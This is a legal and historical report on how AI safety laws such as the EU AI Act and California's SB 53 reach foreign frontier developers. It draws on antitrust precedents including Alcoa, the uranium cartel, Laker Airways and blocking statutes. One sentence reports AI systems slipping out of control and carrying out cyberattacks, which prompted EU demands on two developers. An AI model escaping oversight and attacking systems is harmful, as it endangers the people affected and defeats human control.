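# Extraterritorial AI safety law and conflicting obligations for frontier developers

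## What it means for a law to reach abroad

Extraterritorial law governs conduct, people or companies outside the territory of the state that made it. States have long written such law for price-fixing, securities fraud and personal data, and in the last few years several have extended it to artificial intelligence. This report covers safety rules, which require companies to assess what a powerful model could do, guard against its most serious dangers, and tell a regulator when something goes wrong. The rules apply to a handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the governments writing the rules have no such company at home. One developer can therefore owe duties to many governments at once, and it is unclear whether that will push developers toward common standards, split the market into national regimes, or produce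 laws that nobody obeys.

Suppose a company with its offices and data centres in California trains a model there and sells access over the internet in a hundred countries. The training run takes 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, the usual measure of a model's scale. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute, defines a frontier model as one trained above 10^26 operations, so this model qualifies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and this run is twenty times that threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both thresholds. If the training data included personal data of EU residents, the training itself probably broke the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose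 AI in Regulation* (2025). California's AI laws can also apply abroad. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes them as following the location of the user, so that a developer in Paris with Californian customers falls under them.

In October 2026 the European Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, both Californian companies, after AI systems slipped out of control and carried out cyberattacks, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026). Lawyers soon disputed whether the AI Act reached that far, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

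This kind of argument is hard to avoid because of where frontier developers are based. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and never by less than four. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a looser standard and counts 50 "notable" models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are all headquartered in California, and the main Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues put both below the 10^26 threshold, based on outside estimates of their computing power. For almost every other government,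 a law on frontier models is therefore a law about foreign companies. Schwab and colleagues say such a state "cannot license or tax" these companies, which slightly overstates the problem, since a state can still decide who sells within its borders.

### Making a rule and making it stick

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers because different limits apply to each. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to a particular party, mostly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, for example by seizing money or closing an office. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes these definitions from the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of American foreign relations law that courts consult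 but that has no legal force of its own. The EU can prescribe for the Californian developer by passing an act, and a European authority can hear a case against it and order a fine, but neither can send officers to San Francisco to enforce the order.

Britain's Online Safety Act shows how much depends on the power to enforce a law abroad. The regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Act against websites all over the world. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's director for online safety reported 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million (Griffiths, 2026). Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. He explained that if a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a judgment from a British court and have bailiffs seize property. If it has none, Ofcom must look for people and property abroad, and a foreign court may have to recognise the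 British judgment before anyone pays.

The American message board 4chan, which says it has no presence or operations outside the United States, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026) quotes the court's remark that any judgment would likely have to be enforced in the United States, where American courts could protect the company. He also quotes Ofcom's chief executive telling MPs that, if foreign courts obstruct the regulator, at some point it will have to accept that it cannot recover the money. Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, calls this a defeat, but the admission was about money. Ofcom can also restrict a site's access to the British market by asking a court for an order that cuts off the site's income from Britain or blocks it there. Griffiths notes, however, that at present Ofcom cannot get such an order merely because a company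 has not paid a fine.

Clearview AI, an American company that matches faces against photographs scraped from the web, made a similar argument in Europe. When the Dutch data-protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview said it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable, The Paypers reported. France had already fined the company €20 million and then, in 2023, fined it again for not paying, according to Fortune (2024). A state can keep applying its law to a foreign company in this way even if the company does not pay.

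Unlike 4chan, frontier developers have offices and paying customers in Europe, and large contracts to lose. Griffiths expects bigger firms to be more likely to pay for much the same reason. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies fought Ofcom's demands for data in 2026 and lost, though the court ruled on whether the demands were disproportionately burdensome. A market state therefore has real leverage over a developer, but only while its market is worth more to the company than the cost of compliance. A developer can always leave the market or withhold its newest model.

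### The grounds for prescribing

Lawyers still start from a case about a collision at sea. On 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute him because no rule forbade it.

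In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey. It held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory without permission, but may make and apply law at home about things done abroad. A state has "a wide measure of discretion" to do this and needs no special permission. The court added that the deaths had happened on a Turkish ship, which counted as Turkish territory, so Turkey could treat the offence as committed there even though the accused, Demons, had been on a French ship. Turkey was able to arrest him, however, because his ship docked there. France believed the prosecutors had used an article of the Turkish penal code that covered foreigners' offences abroad only if the offender was arrested in Turkey.

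Later practice asks for more than the absence of a prohibition. The 1987 edition of the Restatement, the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, lists the accepted bases:

- territory: conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part inside the state;
- effects: conduct elsewhere that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect inside it;
- nationality: what the state's own nationals do, at home or abroad;
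- protection of the state: certain conduct by foreigners abroad that is directed against its security or a few other state interests.

Any state may prosecute a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, wherever they happen. For the Californian training run, territory and nationality both support American jurisdiction. Other governments have to rely on the effects felt inside their borders, a basis that American antitrust courts made famous, or on the sale and use of the model there, which they can call conduct on their own territory. Protection of the state would be a stretch as a basis, even for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because a company training a product for sale is not obviously directing anything against anybody's security.

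A state's basis for jurisdiction can also be too weak. The 2018 edition, the Restatement (Fourth), requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, and Ryngaert regrets that its drafters did not say more about what makes a connection genuine. His test case is a payment between foreigners whose only link to the United States is that it clears in dollars through an American bank. A similar question would arise for AI if a country tried to regulate a developer that sells nothing there but whose model a few people there have downloaded.

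Because several states can have a valid basis for jurisdiction at once, the 1987 Restatement added a test of reasonableness. Even a state with a valid basis was not to exercise jurisdiction if doing so would be unreasonable, judged by eight factors that included the strength of the link, other states' interest in regulating the activity, and the likelihood of conflict with their rules. If two states both met this test and their rules conflicted, each was to weigh both states' interests and defer if the other's was clearly greater. The 2018 edition concluded that state practice did not support case-by-case balancing as a requirement of international law, and kept only a weaker principle for American judges interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert, who had once hoped that courts would adopt the 1987 version, could find only two decisions in its favour, one German and one American. He still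 thinks that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality set some outer limit, but international law has no working rule for deciding whose AI law prevails when two states each have a fair claim.

### Comity and true conflict

Most of the restraint that exists is called comity. Dodge (2015), in *International Comity in American Law*, traces nearly all the doctrines that link American courts to foreign legal systems back to it. The Restatement (Fourth) defines it as deference to foreign states that international law does not require, a wording that Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on International Comity* prefers to older and narrower ones. For example, an American judge might limit the documents a company must hand over because they are stored in another country. No treaty obliges her to do so, and another judge might decide otherwise.

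A true conflict exists when obeying one state's law means breaking another's. In the Vitamin C litigation, for example, Chinese exporters had fixed prices, which American law forbids, but they said Chinese law required it. A US appeals court accepted this and dismissed the claims. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* argues that the court was wrong, partly because the companies had not shown that they were likely to suffer severe sanctions in China for refusing to fix prices. Proof of a conflict matters because a company that pleads conflicting duties has an interest in finding them.

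Most clashes between laws are milder. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the US Supreme Court considered London reinsurers accused of colluding in breach of American antitrust law, who argued that their conduct was lawful in Britain. The majority saw no true conflict because British law did not require what American law prohibited, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both by not colluding. Similarly, when one rule is simply stricter, a firm can follow the stricter one everywhere. With the two compute thresholds, a developer that treats every model above 10^25 operations as covered satisfies the scope of both the European and the Californian law, though this takes some extra work.

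Some rules differ without one being stricter than the other. Schwab and colleagues cite research finding that California's concepts of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the EU regime. A developer subject to both regimes has to meet both sets of requirements, which is tedious but possible. In Canada, where federal and provincial rules overlap, *SCITUS* (2026) finds that AI requirements mostly add to each other rather than conflict.

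Under the *Hartford* definition, two states' laws conflict only when a company cannot obey both. But a government that deliberately leaves an industry alone has also made a policy, and a strict foreign rule can defeat that policy even when companies can obey both states' laws. Britain argued this in 1993 in a brief supporting the reinsurers. A home state that wants its AI developers lightly regulated could make the same complaint about European rules, even if its developers can obey them.

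### Convergence, fragmentation, neutralization

Convergence means that developers end up following common safety standards in most of the places where they operate. It can happen when firms apply one state's rule worldwide or when other states copy it. Both are called the "Brussels Effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules abroad. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use the phrase for too many things. He separates the formal reach of an EU law from imitation by foreign legislatures, voluntary adoption by companies, and the export of EU standards through treaties. This distinction matters because a law's formal reach is no evidence that anyone has converged on it. Better evidence would be a developer voluntarily doing in Brazil what only EU law requires. Similar vocabulary is not enough either. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and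 found that sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas of AI governance, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions they recorded were in binding law.

Fragmentation means that national regimes are incompatible, so what a developer may release or must build into a model depends on the country. Its signs are models that differ between markets, features that are missing in some markets, and companies pulling out. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls the clash of jurisdictions the biggest obstacle to making AI rules work together, and cites the AI Act's compliance costs for companies outside the EU as an example. Higher costs alone do not establish fragmentation, however, because a firm that adopts the strictest rule everywhere also pays more. Differences in the model itself are strong evidence of fragmentation, while different paperwork for the same model is only weak evidence.

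Neutralization means that a law stays on the books without binding anyone. A home government can cause this deliberately, for example with a blocking statute, which forbids companies to comply with a foreign law or order. It can also happen quietly. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* cites an argument that companies will exploit how the AI Act defines its geographical scope to avoid its duties while still serving European customers. An unpaid fine is fairly clear evidence of neutralization. A lack of enforcement cases is harder to interpret, because the regulator may have no violations to punish or may have stopped trying to enforce the law.

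## Antitrust cases: how the effects test arose and what it provoked

Antitrust law has produced the longest record of disputes over extraterritorial rules, most of them about the US Sherman Act of 1890. The Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade and attempts to monopolise, and it lets private parties sue for three times their losses. It covers commerce "with foreign nations" but does not define how far abroad it reaches. American judges therefore had to decide this themselves (McKinnon 1994, *Federal Judicial and Legislative Jurisdiction over Entities Abroad*), and at first they limited the Act to conduct within the United States.

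### From bananas to aluminium

The first case to test the boundary was the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Banana Co. v. United Fruit Co.* (1909). The courts dismissed it before any trial, so the facts are only what the complaint alleged. In 1903 a man named McConnell started a plantation in Panama, then part of Colombia, and began building a railway to carry his bananas out. United Fruit, a New Jersey company that already dominated the trade, told him to combine with it or stop. American Banana, an Alabama company, bought him out in June 1904. The next month Costa Rican soldiers, supposedly at United Fruit's urging, seized part of the plantation and stopped work on the railway. Someone else then got a Costa Rican court to declare the land his after a hearing with only one side present, and he sold it to United Fruit's agents.

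Both companies were American, and American Banana argued that the scheme was part of a plan to monopolise the banana trade. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes still found it surprising that anyone thought an act of Congress governed what had happened. He wrote that the law of the place where someone acts decides whether the act is lawful, and that another country would interfere with a foreign sovereign by applying its own law. He read "every person" in a statute to mean everyone subject to the legislature, not everyone it might later "be able to catch". Holmes also held that the seizure of the plantation was lawful in Costa Rica because the government itself had carried it out, and that persuading the government to do so was therefore lawful too.

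Transnational Litigation Blog traces the strict rule's decline through two cases, in 1913 and 1917, in which the U.S. Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act to the monopolising of transport routes between the United States and other countries. The Court then decided *United States v. Sisal Sales Corporation* (1927), about a scheme to control the supply of a plant fibre that grew only abroad. The blog calls its facts almost identical to those of *American Banana*, but the parties in *Sisal* had formed their combination inside the United States and carried out part of it there. An American court could therefore still regard itself as judging conduct at home.

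That was no longer possible in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*. According to Smith, Congress had allowed the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, to make the final decision in place of the Supreme Court. Most of the opinion concerns Alcoa's monopoly in the United States. The part about foreign conduct concerns Aluminium Limited, which Alcoa had set up in Canada in 1928 to hold its foreign properties and which had largely the same shareholders as Alcoa.

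In 1931 Limited joined French, German, Swiss and British producers in a cartel called the Alliance, a Swiss corporation that gave each member a production quota. At first the members decided that imports into the United States would not count towards the quotas. In 1936 they replaced the fixed quotas with a system under which a member that produced more than its share paid a royalty to the others, and they agreed that American imports would count. The court found that Alcoa itself had not joined the Alliance, so the agreement was one made abroad by foreign companies about conduct abroad. Raymond, a former State Department lawyer, writes that this was new, because earlier cases had involved American corporations.

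Judge Learned Hand held that the 1936 agreement was unlawful if its members intended to affect imports into the United States and did affect them. He excluded agreements that affected American trade unintentionally, because almost any limit on supply in Europe or South America might do that and Congress could not have wanted the diplomatic trouble. He also assumed, without deciding, that intent alone was not enough. Hand borrowed Holmes's phrase but changed its meaning. He wrote that Congress could reach people whose conduct had consequences in the United States, but did not mean to punish everyone its courts could catch for conduct with "no consequences within the United States".

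Hand found intent easily, since the members had deliberately brought American imports into the quota system. Effect was harder to establish. Average imports had risen from about 15 million pounds in 1932–35 to about 33 million pounds under the new agreement, which hardly suggests a restriction, but American production had grown faster, so imports fell from 15.6 to 12.6 per cent of domestic output. Hand drew no conclusion from either figure. He held that once the government had proved intent, Limited had to prove that there had been no effect, and it had not done so. The test of intended and actual effects was therefore more lenient than it sounds, since nobody had shown an actual effect in the case that established it.

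It was also an easy case in which to announce the rule. Limited had come to court and accepted that a state could impose liability for conduct abroad with consequences at home. The Alliance had not operated since 1938, and the court's remedy was an order not to join another such cartel. Hand added in passing that "these liabilities other states will ordinarily recognize", but over the next forty years some of America's closest allies passed laws to block their recognition.

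### Why the law changed

Congress did not rewrite the Sherman Act to extend it abroad between *American Banana* and *Alcoa*. *Jurisdiction beyond Our Borders* (Phillips Sawyer, 2023) attributes the Act's wider reach to domestic and foreign pressure. At home, courts had distinguished *American Banana* in a series of cases until little of it was left, while Congress pursued contradictory policies. According to an earlier version of the paper, reformers had at first wanted to promote American exports, and so exempted export associations from antitrust law. The foreign pressure came from the cartels of the 1920s and 1930s and their association with fascist governments.

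American companies joined some of those cartels, often because they thought world trade was impossible otherwise, according to *The Antitrust Laws in Foreign Commerce*. By the late 1930s American politicians saw the cartels as a political danger. In a 1938 address cited in Crane's *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, President Roosevelt described the growth of private power beyond the democratic state as the essence of fascism. During the war a Senate subcommittee published a long report on international cartels by the economist Corwin Edwards. A condensed version, *International cartels and world peace* (Edwards, 1944), warned that a single cartel might include the major producers of a whole industry worldwide. The *Alcoa* opinion came three months after that version.

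This history explains well why the government attacked cartels in the 1940s and why few Americans objected when it won. It explains Hand's reasoning less directly, since his discussion of the Alliance relies on precedent and on what Congress must have intended, not on arguments about fascism. The motive made little difference to other countries. Phillips Sawyer describes extraterritorial antitrust as a way to impose an American-led, "hegemonic" order on trading partners, and several of those partners would have agreed.

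English judges were among the first to resist. In 1952 an American court found that Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, had divided up markets with the American firm Du Pont, and ordered ICI to give up certain nylon patents. ICI had already promised rights under those patents to British Nylon Spinners, which sued in England to enforce its contract. The English Court of Appeal ordered ICI not to comply with the American decree. In a passage McKinnon quotes, the court called the decree an assertion of extraterritorial jurisdiction "which we do not recognize". ICI was now under opposite orders from two courts, even though the English court had no blocking statute to rely on.

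### The uranium cartel

The conflict became much worse in the 1970s. Westinghouse, an American maker of nuclear reactors, had promised to supply electricity companies with uranium at fixed prices but had not bought enough to cover its promises. The price of uranium then rose from about $6 or $7 a pound in the early 1970s to around $40 by 1976. Westinghouse told its customers it could not deliver, and they sued.

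In 1976 confidential papers leaked from an Australian uranium company and reached a Californian state agency, which published them. *Extraterritorial Lawmaking* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2026) says the papers confirmed that producers from Australia, Canada, France, South Africa and Britain had formed a cartel. That October Westinghouse sued 29 uranium companies, 20 American and 9 foreign, for fixing the world price. It alleged meetings in France, Australia, South Africa, England, the Canary Islands and Illinois.

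The producers' home governments had firmly supported the cartel, and Canadian officials had helped to organise it. They blamed the United States, whose policy of keeping foreign uranium out of American reactors had closed a huge market to foreign producers and pushed down the price. They argued that without an agreement on prices, the industry outside the United States would "bleed to death for sure". Criddle and Fox-Decent think the judges faced an impossible task, since they could only apply American law or decline to, and either choice would sacrifice one side's uranium policy to the other's.

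Foreign governments then began to block access to evidence. In September 1976 Canada issued regulations making it an offence to disclose documents about the uranium arrangements. Australia passed a law the same year allowing its attorney-general to forbid people to give evidence to foreign courts. In Britain, Westinghouse asked the courts to help it obtain documents and testimony from Rio Tinto Zinc (RTZ), a London mining company. The House of Lords refused in 1977, partly because the witnesses could claim the privilege against self-incrimination and partly because the American government also wanted to use their testimony in a criminal investigation, which the British government considered an infringement of sovereignty.

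American judges were not very sympathetic. *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation*, by Yingling, reports that ten companies told the federal court in Chicago that foreign law prevented them from producing documents during discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence. The judge ordered them to produce the documents anyway. A New Mexico state court went further in a related case over uranium contracts, in which General Atomic, a partnership half owned by Gulf Oil, did not produce documents held in Canada. The court found that Gulf had deliberately kept cartel papers there and entered a default judgment against General Atomic. Canada asked the US Supreme Court to take the case and settle the questions of international law and comity. The Court refused in April 1981, according to Canadian Competition Policy Record's *U.S. Supreme Court Unmoved by Canadian Government Brief on Uranium Marketing*.

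Nine of the companies that Westinghouse sued in Chicago (four Australian, two British, two South African and one Canadian) did not appear in court. One of them tore up the complaint in front of the man who delivered it, according to Westinghouse's lawyer. In January 1979 the trial court entered a default judgment that made all nine liable, and then tried to stop them from moving money out of the country. The Seventh Circuit's *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation* (1980) describes what followed. Within hours of hearing about the first restraining order, RTZ told its subsidiaries to move as much money as possible out of American bank accounts, and about $3.2 million went to Canada. After the next order required notice of any transfer above $10,000, Atlas Alloys, an American subsidiary that was not a defendant, wrote its Canadian parent 481 cheques for slightly less than $10,000 each, totalling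 $3.9 million.

The governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and South Africa filed briefs asking the appeals court to reconsider whether American courts should hear the case. Canada had first sent diplomatic notes, but switched to court briefs on the advice of the US State Department. The judges called it shocking that the governments had "subserviently" presented the absent companies' case. They applied *Alcoa*, noted that no one claimed the governments had required the companies to fix prices, and saw no reason to weigh foreign interests on behalf of defendants who would not appear. Other appeals courts had begun weighing such interests, starting with *Timberlane* in 1976.

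However, the court held that damages against the nine could not be set until the claims against the other twenty defendants were resolved or Westinghouse dropped them. The parties settled in 1981 without a trial, so no court decided on the evidence whether the cartel had raised American prices.

### What a blocking statute does

By then several governments had passed blocking statutes to resist American antitrust enforcement. Jacobson, in *Extraterritorial Application of U.S. Antitrust Laws*, traces those of England, France, Canada and Australia to the uranium cases and to American prosecutions of North Atlantic shipping lines, though some of these laws had earlier versions. The statutes most often forbade companies to hand over evidence, and some also prevented local courts from enforcing American judgments.

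Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act, passed in March 1980, a few weeks after the Seventh Circuit's decision, went further than most. It replaced a narrower law of 1964 on shipping documents. Its main provisions work as follows:

- Section 1 applies when another country regulates international trade in a way that reaches conduct outside its own territory and threatens British trading interests. A minister can order people doing business in Britain to report foreign demands, and can then forbid them to comply.
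- Section 2 lets a minister forbid anyone in Britain to give commercial documents or information to a foreign court or authority, for example because the demand infringes British sovereignty or amounts to a search for evidence before any case has begun.
- Section 3 makes disobedience a crime punishable by a fine, but not by prison.
- Section 4 stops British courts from helping a foreign court to obtain evidence if a minister certifies that its request infringes British sovereignty.
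- Section 5 bars British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages. This covers the whole award, including the part that compensates for the actual loss. Ministers can extend the bar to judgments under particular foreign competition laws.
- Section 6 is the clawback. A British company that has paid multiple damages abroad can sue in Britain to recover everything above the actual loss.

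Suppose an American court finds that a British firm caused a loss of $30 million, and trebles the award to $90 million. If the firm has no property in the United States, section 5 protects it by stopping the winner from collecting in Britain. If the firm has American property and pays, section 6 lets it sue the winner in Britain for the $60 million above the actual loss. A company cannot use this clawback if its main place of business is in the country where it lost the case, or if the dispute was entirely about what it did there. Even when the clawback is available, the British firm can collect only if the American winner has assets in Britain or in a country that will enforce the British judgment.

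Sections 1 and 2 have no effect until a minister acts, so Britain could aim them at particular disputes, but it seldom did. Between 1980 and 1992 ministers made four orders under the Act, concerning American export controls during the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, American antitrust proceedings against airlines in 1983, Australian trade practices law in 1988, and the American embargo on Cuba in 1992. The clawback attracted the most attention from lawyers but produced no reported recovery in an antitrust case during those years.

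### Laker Airways

The 1983 order arose from a lawsuit over the collapse of Laker Airways. Freddie Laker's British airline had sold cheap transatlantic flights since 1977 and went bankrupt in February 1982. That November its liquidator sued in a federal court in Washington. He claimed that rival airlines had conspired to undercut Laker's fares until it failed, and had then pressed its lenders to abandon a rescue. The defendants included Pan Am, TWA, British Airways, British Caledonian, Lufthansa and Swissair. With damages trebled, the claim exceeded $1 billion.

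In January 1983 the four European airlines asked the High Court in London to stop the liquidator from pursuing his American case against them. They obtained an interim anti-suit injunction, an order that forbids someone to pursue a case in another country's court. It was effective because the liquidator was in England and could go to prison for disobeying. He feared that the remaining defendants would do the same and soon leave him with nobody to sue, so he went back to Harold Greene, the judge in Washington. In March Greene issued an injunction barring the American defendants and two other European airlines, KLM and Sabena, from asking an English court to end the American case.

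In May the High Court reversed its position and allowed the American claim against the two British airlines to go ahead. In June the British government used the 1980 Act, which had been passed to protect British companies, to forbid people doing business in Britain, other than American airlines, to comply with American antitrust measures in the dispute or to send commercial documents and information from Britain for use in it. A month later the Court of Appeal forbade the liquidator to sue British Airways and British Caledonian in Washington, reasoning that they could no longer defend themselves properly there because the government's order kept back their evidence.

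Neither side's courts could resolve this conflict alone. In March 1984 the appeals court in Washington upheld Greene's injunction. Judge Malcolm Wilkey wrote for the majority that Greene had only protected his power to hear a case already before him, while the sole purpose of the English proceedings was to end that case. Wilkey also doubted that judges could sensibly weigh the American interest in antitrust against the British interest in opposing it, because these were political choices and he was an official of one of the two governments.

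The House of Lords ended the deadlock in July 1984, when it reversed the Court of Appeal and lifted the injunctions that protected the British airlines. Laker's claim existed only under American law, so the liquidator could bring it only in Washington, and the airlines had chosen to do business in the United States knowing its law. The Lords accepted that the government's order was valid but did not think it justified stopping the case. In November President Reagan closed a separate criminal investigation of the airlines for foreign-policy reasons. The defendants settled in 1985, paying roughly $50 million for Laker's creditors and $8 million to Sir Freddie.

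### France and the *Aérospatiale* decision

France, by contrast, passed a law in 1968, in response to American investigations of shipping, that prohibited the disclosure of sensitive commercial information to foreign authorities. An amendment in July 1980 made it much broader. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, no one may request, seek or hand over economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical documents for use as evidence in foreign proceedings. People who receive such a demand must tell the responsible minister. Offenders risk a fine or up to six months in prison.

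Unlike the British Act, this ban applies automatically, without a minister deciding whether a particular case matters to France. Read literally, it makes much routine litigation a crime, but French prosecutors did not enforce it that broadly. The first reported conviction came in 2007, when France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer who had sought information from a company director for use in an American lawsuit.

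The US Supreme Court considered the French law in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), which was not an antitrust case. Two French state-owned companies had built a small plane that crashed in Iowa in 1980, and the injured pilot and passenger sued. The companies took part in early discovery. When the plaintiffs asked for more, the companies objected that French law made it a crime to answer except through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which one country's courts ask another's for help collecting evidence.

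All nine justices agreed that the treaty was not the only lawful route. Five of them also refused to require plaintiffs to try it first, and told judges to decide case by case, weighing factors such as how important and specific the request was, where the information came from, whether there was another way to get it, and what each country stood to lose. The other four would have started from a presumption in favour of using the treaty.

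The Court said in a footnote that a blocking statute does not deprive an American court of the power to order a party before it to produce evidence, even if producing it would be a crime abroad. The foreign law is still relevant, but mainly because its terms and enforcement may show that the foreign state has a real interest in keeping particular material secret. A ban that covers nearly everything and is rarely enforced is weak evidence of such an interest. Lower courts have since ordered production in most disputes over the French law, often noting that prosecutions under it are rare.

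American courts showed some leniency to companies that could not obey both American and foreign law. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company had tried hard to produce bank records that Swiss law protected. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have dismissed the company's case for failing to produce them, though he could count the missing records against it. General Atomic received no such leniency in New Mexico because the court believed that Gulf had deliberately created its own difficulty.

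### Did blocking work?

These laws mainly made American antitrust law harder to enforce, and none of them stopped it from applying to companies with assets or business to lose in the United States. Westinghouse had to proceed without some of its evidence and chase money through hundreds of cheques, and Laker's liquidator spent much of 1983 and 1984 in litigation over where he could sue. Blocking also hurt companies it was supposed to help. General Atomic lost a case partly because of documents in Canada, and the British airlines settled even though their government had intervened for them.

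Blocking protected property at home better than it protected business abroad. A company that kept its assets in Britain had little to fear from an American treble-damages judgment. 4chan, with its assets in the United States, is in roughly the same position today with respect to fines from Ofcom, the British regulator. Large AI developers are more like the airlines because they have European business to lose, and an order from Washington not to comply with a European rule would not protect that business.

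The governments also made gains outside the courts. A president, rather than any ruling on blocking, ended the criminal investigation of the airlines. After the uranium cases, the United States agreed with Australia and Canada to consult before future antitrust conflicts. The protests and statutes probably contributed to both outcomes, although their influence is hard to separate from that of ordinary diplomacy between allies.

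All of this evidence comes from disputes that escalated. *Uranium* and *Laker* produced long opinions because nobody backed down early. If a company quietly changed its contracts, or an official dropped an inquiry after a call from an embassy, there would be no reported case. The American authorities also chose which conduct to pursue, and *Courts without Borders* (2016) describes the United States as a "frequent yet selective" regulator of activities abroad. The reported cases therefore make conflict look more common than it was. They may also make blocking statutes look less effective than they were, because they omit plaintiffs whom the 1980 Act deterred from suing British companies.

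## Antitrust cases: how the conflicts were contained

Conflicts on the scale of *Uranium* and *Laker* became rare after the 1980s, although American antitrust law still applied to conduct abroad. Judges tried to limit its reach case by case, and Congress narrowed it by statute. Foreign governments gradually stopped objecting to the effects test and began to use it themselves, and competition agencies started consulting each other before they acted. The judges' efforts probably contributed least to the decline in conflicts, although lawyers have written a great deal about them.

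### Balancing in the courts

In the early 1970s Timberlane Lumber, an Oregon partnership, bought into a struggling Honduran mill to ship wood to the United States. Bank of America held other claims on the mill. According to Timberlane, the bank wanted to protect rival mills that it financed, so it refused to sell its claims to Timberlane and passed them to a competitor. The claims eventually went to a man who had the mill's property seized through the Honduran courts. A court-appointed official, allegedly paid by the bank, used guards and troops to close the mill.

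Timberlane sued in California under the Sherman Act. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because he saw no direct and substantial effect on American foreign commerce. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it. Judge Herbert Choy's opinion called the effects test incomplete because it ignored other countries' interests. A restraint that affects American trade also affects another country's, perhaps much more. Choy also noted that the Justice Department had filed some 248 foreign-trade antitrust cases by May 1973 and had not lost one for lack of jurisdiction.

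Choy kept the requirement of an actual or intended effect on American commerce, and asked whether that effect was large enough to violate the Act. He then added a question about comity and fairness, which judges were to answer by weighing seven factors:

- how far American law would conflict with foreign law or policy;
- the nationality of the parties and where they do business;
- how far enforcement by either country is likely to secure compliance;
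- how large the effects on the United States are compared with effects elsewhere;
- whether the defendants meant to harm or affect American commerce;
- whether they could have foreseen that they would;
- how much of the conduct took place in the United States.

When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit eight years later, as *Timberlane Lumber Company v. Bank of America National Trust and Savings Association* (1984), the judges went through the list and found that only nationality and, slightly, enforcement favoured hearing it. Honduras had supplied less than 0.1 per cent of American lumber imports, nearly everything had happened in Honduras, and the bank seemed more interested in getting its money back than in influencing American trade. The judges also found a significant conflict with Honduran law, which let competitors divide markets and fix prices as long as they were not effectively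 monopolists. They upheld a dismissal. The result was sensible, but the trial judge had reached it before 1976 by looking only at the effect on the United States.

Several other appeals courts adopted balancing, though not all weighed the same considerations. *Prologue Part 3* (Jenkins, 2019) lists nine in one court's version and five in another's. In *Laker*, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to balance at all.

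In *Hartford Fire*, two courts weighed the *Timberlane* factors and reached opposite results. Nineteen American states had accused insurers, including London reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), of conspiring to make certain kinds of cover unavailable, such as pollution cover. The trial judge dismissed the claims because the conflict with English law and policy outweighed the other factors. The Ninth Circuit reinstated the claims. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, the appeals judges thought every factor except the conflict with British policy favoured exercising jurisdiction.

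### A narrow meaning of conflict

In 1993 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the reinsurers by five votes to four. Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, held that comity could not help these defendants because they could obey both countries' laws and so faced no true conflict, even though Britain regulated the London market thoroughly and approved of what they had done. He left open whether a court may ever decline to hear an antitrust case out of comity. The American government had suggested a somewhat wider definition, under which a conflict would also exist if obeying American law frustrated a clear foreign policy, but the majority did not adopt it.

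Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the majority should have asked whether Congress meant the Sherman Act to cover this conduct, presuming that Congress respects international limits on its power. He took those limits from the 1987 Restatement. Its comment that no conflict exists when a company can obey both laws applies only after a court has found both states' claims reasonable, a step he thought the majority had skipped. He found the American claim plainly unreasonable because British companies had acted mainly in Britain, under British regulation, in an industry that Congress had partly exempted from antitrust law. He predicted "sharp and unnecessary conflict" with America's closest trading partners.

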